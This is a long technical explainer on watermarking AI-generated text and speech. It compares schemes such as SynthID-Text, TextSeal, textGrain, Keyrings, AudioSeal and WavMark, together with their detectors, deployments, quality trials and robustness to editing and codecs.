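A Bayesian detector instead estimates the probability that the text is marked. In the simplified form that Omidi and colleagues analyse, it starts with initial odds that the text is marked and adjusts them for each score. A 1 multiplies the odds by (3 − *C*)/2, and a 0 multiplies them by (1 + *C*)/2. At a *C* of 0.38 these factors are 1.31 and 0.69. At a *C* of 1 both factors are 1, so a round with no entropy left changes nothing. Computing the true *C* requires the model's probabilities, which the detector doesn't have, so it uses typical values learned from samples of marked and unmarked text. Omidi and colleagues prove that, with this detector, extra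 rounds never reduce the detection rate, though they eventually stop improving it. The calculation takes considerably longer than a simple mean.

Sander and colleagues object to the Bayesian detector's dependence on training samples. They found that it became much less reliable on texts unlike those it was trained on. Its output is also not a p-value, so it has no guaranteed false positive rate. They could not reproduce the published results from the published description.

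Studies disagree on whether SynthID-Text or Gumbel-max sampling works better. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text detected more marked texts at the same length, particularly where entropy was low. Omidi and colleagues give the detection rates for 400-token answers as 85% for SynthID-Text and 73% for Gumbel-max sampling, at a false positive rate of 1%. Fernandez and colleagues, and later Sander and colleagues, found that Gumbel-max sampling was better. The detectors may explain part of the disagreement, because Dathathri and colleagues used the Bayesian detector for SynthID-Text while Sander and colleagues used a weighted mean. The comparison by Sander and colleagues would be more relevant to a provider that needs a p-value it can defend.

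### Preserving single tokens and preserving whole texts

Both schemes give each token its correct probability when averaged over keys. Dathathri and colleagues call this single-token non-distortion, the weakest of several levels of non-distortion. It doesn't guarantee that a whole text is as probable as it would have been without the watermark.

Gumbel-max sampling can distort the probability of text that repeats a phrase. Suppose a weather report contains the words "today was cold and" twice, and both times the model gives "grey" a probability of 30%. An ordinary sampler makes two independent draws, so it writes "grey" in both places 9% of the time. With a four-token window, Gumbel-max sampling computes the same numbers in both places and must choose the same word, so it writes "grey" twice 30% of the time. Each "grey" still has a probability of 30%, but a report with two of them is more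 than three times as likely as it should be.

A tournament weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, because it reuses the same scores with new draws. With one round, "grey" appears in both places 10.8% of the time, and more rounds raise that figure towards 30%.

The repetition can also spread until the text loops. If the same four tokens come up again and the same token follows, the next four-token window is also a repeat, and the one after that may be too.

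For this reason, Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) defines a distortion-free watermark more strictly, as one that preserves the probabilities of whole texts, at least up to some maximum length. The Stanford researchers say that Aaronson's scheme, like the green list, systematically biases the output, and that the bias is obvious for some prompts. Aaronson's claim that his scheme causes no loss of quality is therefore true of each choice taken alone, but it holds for a long text only under a further condition.

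Dathathri and colleagues meet that condition with repeated context masking, a method they took from earlier work. While it writes a response, the software keeps a list of the windows it has already used. When a window is new, it chooses the next token with the keyed numbers and adds the window to the list. When a window is already on the list, it makes an ordinary random draw and leaves that token unmarked. In the weather report, the first "today was cold and" would lead to a keyed choice and the second to an independent one, which brings the chance of two "greys" back to 9%. No keyed number now influences two choices in the same response, so for any prompt and any complete response

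average over keys of P(response, given prompt and key) = P(response, given prompt)

where the right-hand side is the probability without a watermark. This is single-sequence non-distortion. Masking works with Gumbel-max sampling too, and it costs little in ordinary prose. Sander and colleagues left it out of most of their tests because repeated windows of three or more tokens are rare in practice. That is less likely to be true of a contract or a price list, where the same phrases keep coming back.

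Single-sequence non-distortion applies to each response separately and does not guarantee variety between responses. The list of used windows restarts with each response, but the key stays the same. If a thousand people ask for the next word after "The weather today was cold and", a key with the first-round scores in the example favours "grey" for all of them. Dathathri and colleagues accept this reduction in variety in their standard setting. The scores differ from one window to the next, so no individual reader would notice a consistent preference for "grey", but somebody who sent the same prompt many times could measure one.

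The software can reduce the effect by keeping the list of windows for longer. If it checks each window against those used in the last *K* responses, the guarantee extends to any *K* responses taken together. But it leaves another token unmarked each time it finds a match, so common openings would soon carry no mark. The provider would also have to store and search a growing list of windows. Dathathri and colleagues used a *K* of 1 for most of their experiments.

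## Running a text watermark in a commercial model

A company that watermarks a chatbot's text has problems that researchers testing one answer at a time can ignore. Many people send the same prompt, the servers use shortcuts that assume ordinary random sampling, and customers may leave if they think the writing has got worse. Google's SynthID-Text, Meta's TextSeal, OpenAI's textGrain and Mistral's Keyrings are all distortion-free and differ mainly in how they deal with these problems.

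### Different answers to the same prompt

Plain Gumbel-max sampling returns the same answer whenever a user repeats a prompt, and making the answers vary weakens the watermark. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) prove in *TextSeal2*, Meta's second paper on its watermark, that this trade-off is unavoidable in any distortion-free scheme, because the average evidence a detector gains from a token can't exceed the entropy that the key removes from it. For example, if a model chooses between "overcast", "grey" and "windy" with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the choice has 1.49 bits of entropy. If the key removes half of that, the detector gains at most 0.74 bits from the word on average, and the remaining entropy lets the word vary between answers.

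SynthID-Text's tournament already leaves some choices to chance. Fewer rounds leave more variety and a weaker mark.

TextSeal has two keys, and the software picks one at random for each token. If the two keys would produce different tokens at 20 points in a press release, the same prompt could yield any of about a million versions. The text doesn't show which key produced a token, so the detector computes the score under both and averages them. If each key is used half the time, averaging halves the amount by which marked text exceeds the score expected of unmarked text, but reduces random variation only by a factor of √2. The detector therefore needs about twice as much text to reach the same confidence.

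TextSeal2 avoids this loss by blending keyed and ordinary randomness in every token. The formula comes from AutoMark, a 2026 scheme by Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev. It replaces the keyed number *R* with

*R*′ = Φ(*ρ* Φ⁻¹(*R*) + √(1 − *ρ*²) *η*)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a number between 0 and 1 into a value on the bell curve, Φ converts it back, and *η* is fresh noise from the same bell curve. If "grey" has a keyed number of 0.9 and *ρ* is 0.8, noise of −1, 0 or 1 changes the keyed number to 0.66, 0.85 or 0.95. The result is still equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the model's probabilities don't change. A *ρ* of 1 gives plain Gumbel-max sampling and a *ρ* of 0 gives unmarked text. When *ρ* is about 0.81, the key removes half the entropy.

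TextSeal2 still has two keys, so that Meta could publish one and keep the other secret, but it adds their bell-curve values and treats the sum as a single key. When both schemes produced equally varied text and the false positive rate was 0.1%, TextSeal2's detection rate for 100-token answers was 8 to 22 percentage points higher than TextSeal's, depending on the model.

Mistral randomises once per request. Keyrings holds several sets of keys, up to 64 in the company's tests, and the software secretly picks one set for each answer. With 64 sets, two people who send the same prompt have a 1 in 64 chance of getting the same set. A detector that tries every set and reports the best match has 64 chances of a false alarm, so it needs a threshold 64 times as strict. Meeting that threshold takes six more bits of evidence, however long the text is, which matters little for a 400-word release but considerably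 for a two-line reply. Mistral can also add AutoMark's blend for more variety.

### OpenAI's entropy budget

textGrain, which OpenAI introduced in October 2026, limits the loss of variety directly. The provider chooses a fraction β (beta), and the key may remove at most that fraction of each token's entropy. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe a procedure that comes down to three steps for each token:

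1. The software uses the key and the seed window to sort the vocabulary into blocks. It also fills a table with keyed random numbers, with one row for each block and a fixed number of columns.
2. It spreads the model's probability over the cells. Each row must add up to the probability of its block, and all columns must have equal totals. Within those limits, it moves probability towards cells with high keyed numbers until it has used up the budget.
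3. It selects a column with the key, draws a block according to the probabilities in that column, and draws a word from the block in the model's original proportions.

Here is a table with two blocks and two columns:

| Block | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| overcast | 40% | 10% |
| grey, windy | 10% | 40% |

Without a watermark, every cell would hold 25%. If the key selects column 1, the probabilities are 80% for "overcast", 12% for "grey" and 8% for "windy". In column 2 they are 20%, 48% and 32%. The two columns average to the original 50%, 30% and 20%. Knowing the column removes 0.28 of the 1.49 bits of entropy, or about 19%, so this table fits a 19% budget.

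If the press officer repeats the prompt, the key selects the same column, but "overcast" is still only 80% likely, so the drafts will probably differ after a few such choices. The detector recomputes the table and the column, looks up the number for each word's block, and converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. It then adds up the same logarithmic score as in Gumbel-max sampling.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain is harder to detect than Gumbel-max sampling when text is very predictable. They consider a text of *n* tokens in which a share *n*^(−*p*) still carries the mark after editing, and the chance of any word other than the most likely one is about *n*^(−*q*). As *n* grows, Gumbel-max sampling remains detectable if 2*p* + *q* is below 1, while textGrain with a fixed number of columns requires 2*p* + 2*q* to be below 1. In an unedited text of 10,000 tokens, Gumbel-max sampling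 is therefore detectable until the chance of a less likely word falls to roughly 1 in 10,000, and textGrain until it falls to roughly 1 in 100. These figures are orders of magnitude, since the proof concerns very long texts.

The columns cause the difference. Under Gumbel-max sampling, a word with a probability of one in 1,000 is normally chosen only when its keyed number is as high as the best of 1,000 random draws, which is strong evidence of a watermark. In textGrain with ten columns, the word's number is typically no higher than the best of ten. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee construct another scheme that removes the same entropy and remains detectable where textGrain does not, so the entropy budget does not explain the difference. Adding columns as texts get longer helps, but only with a better detector than the simple sum that OpenAI proposed.

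### Speculative decoding

Providers can speed up a large model by having a small one draft several tokens ahead. The large model then checks the whole batch in a single pass, which takes much less time than writing the tokens one by one. Suppose the small model gives "overcast", "grey" and "windy" probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, while the large model gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The software always accepts "grey" or "windy", but accepts "overcast" only five times in seven. When it rejects "overcast", it discards the rest of the batch and draws a replacement from the words that the small model gave a lower probability than the large one did, here "grey" or "windy" with equal chances. Each word then appears with exactly the probability the large model gave it.

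A watermark complicates the choice of a replacement because the software has already used the keyed numbers to pick "overcast". Given that "overcast" was picked, the numbers for "grey" and "windy" are more likely to be low, so reusing them would distort the text. Ordinary random numbers would leave the replacement unmarked, and a second key would divide the evidence of the watermark between two keys. The software could instead compare the two models' probabilities after watermarking. This preserves the watermark, but the software rejects more drafts and so writes more slowly. In Meta's tests each batch yielded an average of 2.74 tokens, the last of which was nearly always a replacement, so replacements made up more than a third of the text.

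TextSeal drafts words with one key and chooses replacements with the other. TextSeal2 instead reuses the random numbers from drafting. In Gumbel-max sampling, each word has a waiting time of −ln *R* divided by its probability, and the word with the shortest wait wins. If a word hasn't won yet, its remaining wait has the same distribution as a new one. When "overcast" wins at time *t*, a word with draft probability *q* has −ln *R* − *tq* left over. That remainder works as a new random number, and anyone with the key can still detect its effect in the text. TextSeal2 uses the remainders from the whole batch in one further race, which decides both where to stop and which word to write there.

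Sander and colleagues compared the schemes on 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model. They held variety equal by measuring how many short word sequences the answers to the same question shared, and set the false positive rate at 0.1%. The table gives the share of marked answers detected:

| Scheme | Ordinary decoding | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
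| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| AutoMark | 91% | 60% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

The speculative sampling figures are all for versions that accept as many drafts as they would without a watermark. OpenAI's method for textGrain compares the watermarked probabilities instead. It raised detection from 67% to 84%, but each batch yielded 5% fewer tokens. *Improving the Trade-Off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (2026) also argues that the conflict between speed and a strong watermark isn't absolute. In its method, the detector guesses which key produced each token.

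The leftovers also help with repeated phrases, which can send a marked model into a loop. When Sander and colleagues let models write out long chains of reasoning for the October paper, 16% of positions in answers to general questions and 34% in programming answers repeated an earlier three-token window, though in May they had called such repeats rare. SynthID-Text's masking would leave those positions unmarked. TextSeal can use its second key the first time a window recurs, but after that it needs ordinary sampling too. Continuing the earlier race from its leftovers keeps the mark without forcing the same word. Compared with marking each window only once, this raised detection by 3.8 points on general answers of 256 tokens and 7.6 points on programming answers of 512 tokens.

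### Delay

Most watermarking computation can run while the model is computing its next set of probabilities. Meta puts TextSeal's overhead at 0.3% or less, about a third of SynthID-Text's, and found that TextSeal2 stayed within 0.9% of ordinary sampling. textGrain must wait for the probabilities before filling in its table. Filling it took 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in Meta's version, or up to 0.6 seconds for a 200-token release. A stripped-down version took 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds per token, and OpenAI's software may be faster than either.

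Smaller providers don't have to build these optimisations themselves. *Watermarking in vLLM* (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026) describes how Mistral and the software company Red Hat added Gumbel-max watermarking to vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. Their implementation supports speculative decoding and includes measures to keep answers varied.

### Do users notice?

In the largest quality trial, Dathathri and colleagues at Google compared feedback on about 20 million Gemini responses, some with the SynthID-Text watermark and some without. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01 percentage points and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02, which chance could explain. They also had people compare marked and unmarked answers side by side. Anthropic cites both results to support choosing the method for Claude, and found no effect on content, creativity or readability in its own internal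 tests.

The Gemini trial is good evidence that a watermark doesn't spoil individual answers. It provides little evidence about variety, because users rate the answer they see without knowing what other people received. Few users would notice a slightly higher rate of factual errors, either.

Meta had people make 6,000 comparisons between answers with and without the TextSeal watermark, in five languages, and found no perceptible difference. If none of the comparisons was a tie, the margin of error for the overall preference is about 1.3 percentage points. For a single language, with 1,200 comparisons, it is closer to 3 points, so the test could have missed a small problem in one language.

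Meta also ran TextSeal on 12 benchmarks and found no meaningful drop in performance. Mistral reports no significant difference in performance with Keyrings, including on agentic tasks. For code, these tests matter more than reader ratings because code can look good and still fail.

In theory, a distortion-free scheme leaves the average quality of single answers unchanged, so the trials mainly check whether the software implements the scheme correctly. Mistakes are easy to make. When Sander and colleagues deliberately reused the original keyed numbers after rejecting a draft, their statistical test found a bias that few readers would have noticed.

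### Why every maker's scheme wins

Google's researchers found that SynthID-Text beat Gumbel-max sampling. OpenAI reported that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI published no figures for the comparison. Mistral found that Keyrings detected 91–95% of 256-token answers from its ML4 model at a false positive rate of 0.1%, outperforming SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 with a similar loss of variety.

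A company's tests can favor its own scheme without any dishonesty, because each company tests under the conditions it designed for and knows how to tune its own scheme better than its rivals'. Meta's two papers show how much the conditions matter. In May, Sander and colleagues wrote that TextSeal strictly dominated SynthID-Text. In their October results for ordinary decoding, SynthID-Text detected 89% of answers and TextSeal 81%. The May comparison used longer answers, a larger model and a lower temperature, which makes likely words even more likely. The October figures also left out the entropy weighting in TextSeal's detector, although adding it to every scheme didn't change the ranking.

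The comparison is also difficult because Meta had to supply some of its rivals' software. OpenAI hadn't released textGrain's code, so Meta wrote its own version and may have chosen different settings from OpenAI's. AutoMark had no method for speculative decoding, so Meta supplied one, and AutoMark's 60% partly reflects that method. The result also depends on how variety is defined. When Meta counted distinct four-token sequences instead of shared ones, textGrain came out slightly ahead of TextSeal2 in ordinary decoding.

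A strong detector can also make the embedding method look better than it is. Mistral's detector, TextOrca, detected more of TextSeal's watermarked answers than Meta's own detector did. Mistral therefore scored TextSeal2 with both detectors, and Keyrings still led. Using both makes Mistral's comparison more convincing, though Mistral chose the settings.

A fair test would use the same model, prompts, temperature and answer length for every scheme, and allow each the same loss of speed. It would hold variety equal, using a measure the makers had agreed on beforehand. It would set all the thresholds on the same unmarked texts, and give either every detector or none a language model for estimating entropy. Somebody other than the makers would run the test, using the code and settings each maker supplied. Meta's October study meets many of these conditions, and its results without speculative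 decoding are modest. TextSeal2 beat textGrain by 11 points on one model, tied with it on another and trailed it by 5 on a third. For a provider, the choice among the newer schemes probably matters less than whether it uses speculative decoding and what its customers write.

### Code, proofreading and facts

TextSeal2 detected 55% of answers to programming exercises at 256 tokens. On competition mathematics with speculative decoding, it detected only 30% at 2,048 tokens, compared with 89% of general answers a tenth as long. A correct calculation leaves little choice about the next symbol, and so do names, dates and quotations in a factual passage. In a computer program, most of the choice is in comments and arbitrary names, and Anthropic expects Claude's mark to appear mainly in places like these.

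Proofreading is a less obvious case because the model generates the whole text again. But if the reporter asks Claude to correct only the commas in a finished article, each word is nearly certain, because the original is in the prompt. A word with a probability of 99% and one alternative has an expected score of 0.505 in the first round of a SynthID-Text tournament, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text. For the choice between "overcast", "grey" and "windy", the expected score is 0.655. About 31 copied words add as much signal as one open choice, and far more noise. No provider can fix this by choosing a better distortion-free scheme, because all such schemes depend on uncertainty about the next word, and copying leaves very little.

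### OpenAI's earlier refusal

OpenAI had a working prototype in 2022 but decided in 2023 and 2024 not to release a text watermark. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* describes two of the company's concerns, that people could get round the watermark and that it might unfairly affect non-native English writers. Someone who uses ChatGPT to improve their English could face suspicion over ideas that were their own.

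According to the law firm Chamberlain, OpenAI also had a commercial reason for shelving the plan, as its internal research had found that nearly a third of ChatGPT users would use the chatbot less if it marked their text. Survey answers are a poor guide to behavior, but the only company marking its text would have risked losing customers to competitors. The EU AI Act reduces that risk by requiring every provider serving the European market to mark its output.

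### Who marks text now

Anthropic has the broadest deployment. It marks text from supported Claude models worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. It does this in its own apps, in its programming interface (API), and on Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 supported models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2.

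Six of the older Claude models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably watermark their text if a developer changes the temperature, or changes top-p or top-k, which exclude unlikely words. A lower temperature or a shorter list of candidate words reduces entropy, which weakens any watermark.

OpenAI took a narrower approach in October 2026. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo reports that the company planned to mark text from ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent, for eligible users on all plans in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere the mark is off by default. API customers in any country can switch it on for certain models, but the launch documents didn't list the models or explain what makes a user's text eligible.

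Google uses SynthID-Text in the Gemini app and website and has released the code, according to The Decoder. Outsiders can use the code to mark their own models' text, but they can't check for Gemini's mark because the release doesn't reveal Google's key.

Mistral began marking text on December 2, 2026. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* describes marking as the default in Vibe, its chat app, and optional for customers of its API and its developer platform, Studio. Williams (2026), in *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata*, adds that Vibe also marks text from the other companies' models it hosts. This is possible because the watermark is in the sampling software, not the model. Mistral does not mark text from its models for transcribing speech and reading text from images, which makes sense because a good transcript leaves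 the model almost no choice of words.

Meta has released the code for TextSeal. Its October paper lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that have deployed text watermarks, but lists Meta only as having released one. InfoQ (2026) reports that Meta uses C2PA metadata for images, sound and video. Chamberlain reports that Microsoft and Amazon have signed the EU code of practice on marking AI content. Both already deliver marked text from Claude through their cloud services, whether or not they mark the output of their own models.

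## Marking speech in the waveform, the spectrogram or the codec

Speech has far more room for a watermark than text, and auditory masking adds to it. When two sounds of similar frequency occur together, people tend to hear only the louder one. A faint hiss that would be obvious in a pause can't be heard under a vowel at the same frequencies. A watermark can therefore be much stronger during speech than during silence without being noticed.

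Compression relies on the same weakness of the ear. MP3 software, for example, stores masked sounds with very little precision. Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) point out in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* that this puts compression in conflict with watermarking. A compressor that removed every inaudible difference would remove every inaudible watermark. Real compressors keep some of these differences, so watermark designers look for changes that listeners can't hear but that survive compression.

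### Spread spectrum

Audio watermarking dates from the 1990s, and for nearly 30 years engineers designed the patterns by hand, according to *WavMark* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023). One of the main methods was spread spectrum. In its simplest form, the software uses the key to generate a long series of +1s and −1s, one for each sample, scales them down to a tiny amplitude and adds them to the recording. The detector multiplies each sample by the matching +1 or −1 and averages the results. Each speech sample is as likely to be multiplied by −1 as by +1, so the speech mostly cancels out, while the mark always adds to the average. With a mark at 1% of the speech's typical amplitude and 16,000 samples a second, the average is about 1.3 standard deviations above zero after one second and 4 after ten. But the detector has to line up the series with the recording. If somebody has trimmed the start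 or changed the speed, the signs no longer match and the mark cancels out too.

Newer schemes use neural networks to design the pattern. One network adds the mark and another reads it, and training adjusts both until the second network can read the mark easily and listeners can hardly hear it.

### AudioSeal: a score for every sample

San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe AudioSeal, a scheme from Meta that can find a few seconds of synthetic speech inside a longer recording. Each training step works as follows:

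1. A network called the generator receives one second of speech, or 16,000 samples, and produces a faint waveform of the same length. The software adds the two together.
2. The software picks five stretches of a tenth of a second each. For each one, it restores the unmarked speech with a probability of 40%, inserts silence or a piece of another recording with a probability of 20% each, and otherwise leaves the stretch alone.
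3. It applies an edit such as noise, an echo, a filter or a change of speed. It chooses an edit more often if the detector copes badly with it.
4. The detector gives every sample a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the sample carries the mark. Training adjusts both networks to bring the scores closer to the truth.

The second step trains the detector to find where the mark begins and ends. Without it, every training clip would be marked throughout or not at all.

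Training also penalises the generator for marks that people might hear. One penalty, or loss, grows with the size of the added waveform, and another with the difference between the spectrograms before and after marking. A third depends on a separate network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish marked from unmarked speech. The loss with the most weight is based on auditory masking. The software divides the sound into short windows and frequency bands, compares the loudness of the mark and the speech in each, and applies the heaviest penalty where the mark is loudest relative to the speech. As a result, the mark gets louder and quieter with the voice.

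By default, AudioSeal flags a file if its average score is above 0.5, which could miss a short insertion. If a voice generator produced five seconds of a one-minute recording, even perfect scores would average only 0.08. The individual scores would still show where those five seconds were, so an investigator should look at them as well as the average.

AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, enough for 65,536 model identifiers. The detector has separate outputs for the message and for the presence of the mark, so a damaged message doesn't prevent detection.

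The scheme has no separate key. The pattern depends on the parameters of the two networks, so anyone with the published detector can look for the mark. A company that wanted a private version would have to train its own pair of networks and keep their parameters secret.

### WavMark: finding where the message starts

WavMark, by Chen and colleagues at Microsoft and Renmin University, hides 32 bits in each second of sound. It works on the spectrogram and uses an invertible network, one whose calculations can run backwards. The software expands the message to the size of the spectrogram and passes both through eight blocks. If *a* stands for the audio and *m* for the message, each block computes

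*a*′ = *a* + *φ*(*m*)

*m*′ = *m* *e*^*s*(*a*′) + *η*(*a*′)

where *φ*, *s* and *η* are ordinary networks. Anyone who has *a*′ and *m*′ can work out *s*(*a*′) and *η*(*a*′), use them to recover *m*, and then subtract *φ*(*m*) to recover *a*.

After the last block, the software keeps the audio and discards the transformed message. The decoder runs the blocks backwards, with random numbers in place of the discarded message. It can't reverse the calculation exactly, so training has to make the message readable from the audio alone.

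One loss measures errors in the recovered message, another measures the difference between the original and marked recordings, and a discriminator provides a third. Chen and colleagues found it difficult to train for everything at once, so they first trained the network to hide a message, then introduced ten kinds of damage, and finally required the mark to be very quiet.

The decoder must also find the start of a message in a recording that may have been trimmed. The first ten bits are a fixed pattern, which leaves 22 for the message. The decoder reads a set of bits, checks for the pattern, then moves forward a twentieth of a second and repeats, though ten bits will occasionally match by chance. Small errors of position don't matter, because Chen and colleagues shifted the recordings by up to a tenth of a second during training.

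On a server's main processor, WavMark's search takes about 2.6 times as long as the recording lasts. AudioSeal scores the whole recording in a single pass, which San Roman and colleagues found to be up to a hundred times faster. The difference is greatest for unmarked recordings, because WavMark never finds a pattern that would let it skip ahead. A social media platform would therefore spend most of its detection time on unmarked recordings.

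WavMark also needs a full second of audio before it can add a mark, which is awkward in live conversation. It adds audible noise to completely silent recordings. Chen and colleagues attribute the noise to a lack of silent examples in training and recommend leaving silent stretches unmarked.

### Timbre Watermarking and the distortion layer

*Detecting Voice Cloning Attacks via Timbre Watermarking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a watermark for recordings that is meant to carry over into voices cloned from them. Suppose a father hears his daughter's voice on the phone and wants to know where the caller got it. If she had posted videos on a platform that marked the sound of every upload with a message identifying the uploader's account, and the caller had trained a voice generator on those videos, the cloned voice could carry the same message. The mark would link the call to her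 recordings but would not identify the generator.

The scheme turns a recording into a spectrogram. It turns the message, ten bits by default, into a column with one value for each frequency and repeats this column along the whole time axis. A network then combines the repeated column with the spectrogram, and the software converts the result back into sound. To read the message, another network extracts a column from each moment of the recording, and the software averages these columns and decodes the result.

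The detector doesn't have to find where the message starts, because the message is the same at every moment. Trimming a recording removes some of the columns but leaves the others unchanged, and stretching it spreads them out. Ten seconds of speech produce about 860 overlapping columns, so damage to a few of them barely affects the average across them.

Cloning is much harder to survive than trimming, because the cloner's software doesn't copy the daughter's recordings. It learns from them how to produce new speech. Liu and colleagues prepared their networks for this with a distortion layer, a set of operations that damage the marked speech during training. Theirs imitates steps common to many cloning systems:

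1. It rescales the recording so that the loudest point always has the same volume.
2. It reduces the sound to a mel spectrogram, which has finer detail at the low frequencies where the ear is more discriminating.
3. It rebuilds a waveform from that spectrogram with Griffin-Lim, an older algorithm that has to guess the phase, the point each wave has reached in its cycle.

Griffin-Lim does more damage than a modern vocoder. Liu and colleagues chose it hoping that a watermark that survived it would also survive other vocoders.

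The detector processes both the damaged and undamaged versions of the audio, and training penalises mistakes on either. The corrections also pass back through the distortion layer to the network that adds the mark, so that network learns to put the mark where the damage affects it least. The distortion layer is needed only during training.

The edits in AudioSeal's training and the ten kinds of damage in WavMark's serve the same purpose. Some operations, such as MP3 compression, are difficult to include. To pass a correction back, the software has to calculate how a small change in the mark would alter the damaged sound, and it can't do this through MP3 compression because the compression rounds numbers off. San Roman and colleagues apply real MP3 compression on the forward pass, then calculate the correction as if the compression had changed nothing.

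A distortion layer helps a watermark survive the kinds of damage its designers anticipated, and perhaps similar kinds. In their main tests, Liu and colleagues recovered over 99% of the message bits from cloned speech, but every recording of the target speaker used to train the clone carried the watermark. That condition may not hold outside the tests, since a target may have years of unmarked videos online.

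### Marks inside a neural codec

In a neural codec, an encoder turns sound into a latent representation, a compact description made of numbers. Meta's EnCodec produces 128 numbers 75 times a second. A quantiser then rounds the numbers to save space, and a decoder rebuilds the sound.

The rounding usually happens in stages. Suppose one of the numbers is 7.3 and the first stage offers a choice of 0, 5 and 10. The codec picks 5, which leaves 2.3. The second stage offers −2, 0 and 2, and the codec picks 2. The decoder therefore receives 5 + 2 = 7. If a watermark in the waveform raises 7.3 to 7.4, the codec makes the same choices and the change disappears. If the watermark raises it to 7.6, the codec picks 10 and −2, and the decoder receives 8. Real codecs round whole groups of numbers together, but small changes disappear in the same way.

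Between July and September 2026, three groups of researchers tried adding the watermark to the latent representation, hoping that a codec would preserve a change made in the representation it uses itself. The simplest scheme is DeltaMark, by Brulec and colleagues. It converts a 16-bit message into a set of small shifts, adds them to EnCodec's latent values before rounding, and runs the decoder as usual. A given message produces the same shifts for every recording.

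Brulec and colleagues then decoded the marked speech, put it through EnCodec again, and measured how much of the shift remained in its original direction. At 24 kilobits per second, 46% of the learned shift survived, compared with 24% of a random shift of the same size. Rearranging the learned shift among the 128 numbers reduced its survival to 25%, while shuffling it in time reduced survival only to 42%. Training had evidently put more of the shift into the numbers where changes are more likely to survive re-encoding.

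*NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) uses a different codec, SpeechTokenizer, which rounds in eight stages. NeuMark adds 16 message bits to the output of every stage. Of two earlier schemes, TraceableSpeech adds its mark after combining the stages, and VoiceMark marks only the seven stages that describe the speaker, leaving out the first, which mainly holds the words.

In *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) first tried passing the marked numbers through the quantiser, which rounds them, before decoding. They recovered at most about 70% of the message bits, compared with 50% from guessing, apparently because the rounding erased the mark. Making a small shift in the unrounded numbers worked better.

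These marks, like AudioSeal's, depend on trained networks. *Latent Secret Spin*, by Coletta, Todisco and colleagues (June 2026), presents a method that uses a secret key and doesn't require training a watermarking network. It converts EnCodec's latent numbers into quantities that normally vary independently, then rotates selected pairs of them by about 10 degrees, which makes each pair slightly correlated. The key determines the pairs and, for every tenth of a second, the direction of rotation. The detector measures the correlations, reverses the sign of those that should be negative, and adds them up, much as in spread spectrum. With the right key, a marked ten-second clip outscored an unmarked one 99.6% of the time. With the wrong key, the result was no better than chance. But the detector also needs a number specific to each recording, which someone who has recorded a stranger's call would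 have no way of knowing.

### Marking during synthesis

The methods so far can mark existing speech, but a provider can instead build the mark into the voice generator. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) reviews three such schemes for diffusion models, which produce sound by starting with noise and removing it step by step. GROOT feeds the message into this process, SOLIDO fine-tunes the generator to add it, and Smark places it in the lower frequencies.

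These schemes have no separate marking step that a user of an open-weight model could skip. But the provider has to retrain or fine-tune each generator, and can't mark recordings made by other means. The marks aren't necessarily harder to remove, either. Chernin and Fetaya cite other researchers' conjecture that codecs would remove these marks too, because the marks are just as faint.

Some generators produce speech as a series of codec tokens, and a provider could use a key to choose those tokens, as in a text watermark. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* takes this approach to marking synthetic audio. Detection is more complicated than for text because the detector receives only sound. It has to run the codec's encoder to recover the tokens, and some may differ from the ones the generator chose.

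*DuraMark* (Mou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in the rhythm of the speech by adjusting the length of syllables as the generator produces them. A codec can replace every sample and still preserve the rhythm, since listeners would notice if it didn't. The disadvantage is probably low capacity, because people speak only about five syllables a second and a short voicemail would give the detector little to measure.

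### How researchers measure audibility

The simplest measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the speech with the energy of the change. The scale-invariant version, SI-SNR, ignores differences in volume. For original speech *s* and marked speech *w*, it is

SI-SNR = 10 log₁₀( ‖*αs*‖² / ‖*αs* − *w*‖² )

where *α* is the change of volume that brings the two closest together. The unit is the decibel. At 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the energy of the change, and at 30 it has 1,000 times.

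PESQ, a standard for testing telephone networks, uses a model of human hearing to predict how listeners would rate the sound. Scores above 4 indicate good quality, and unmarked recordings scored 4.64 in tests by Hu and colleagues. STOI estimates how easily people could understand the words, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

Wu and colleagues applied these measures to 2,620 recordings of people reading aloud. The last column compares the marked speech with an unmarked copy that had been through the same codec:

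| Scheme | SI-SNR | PESQ | STOI | PESQ against codec copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavMark | 37.3 dB | 4.23 | 0.997 | – |
| AudioSeal | 26.8 dB | 4.43 | 0.998 | – |
| Timbre Watermarking | 27.9 dB | 3.86 | 0.993 | – |
| TraceableSpeech | 1.1 dB | 2.50 | 0.927 | 4.24 |
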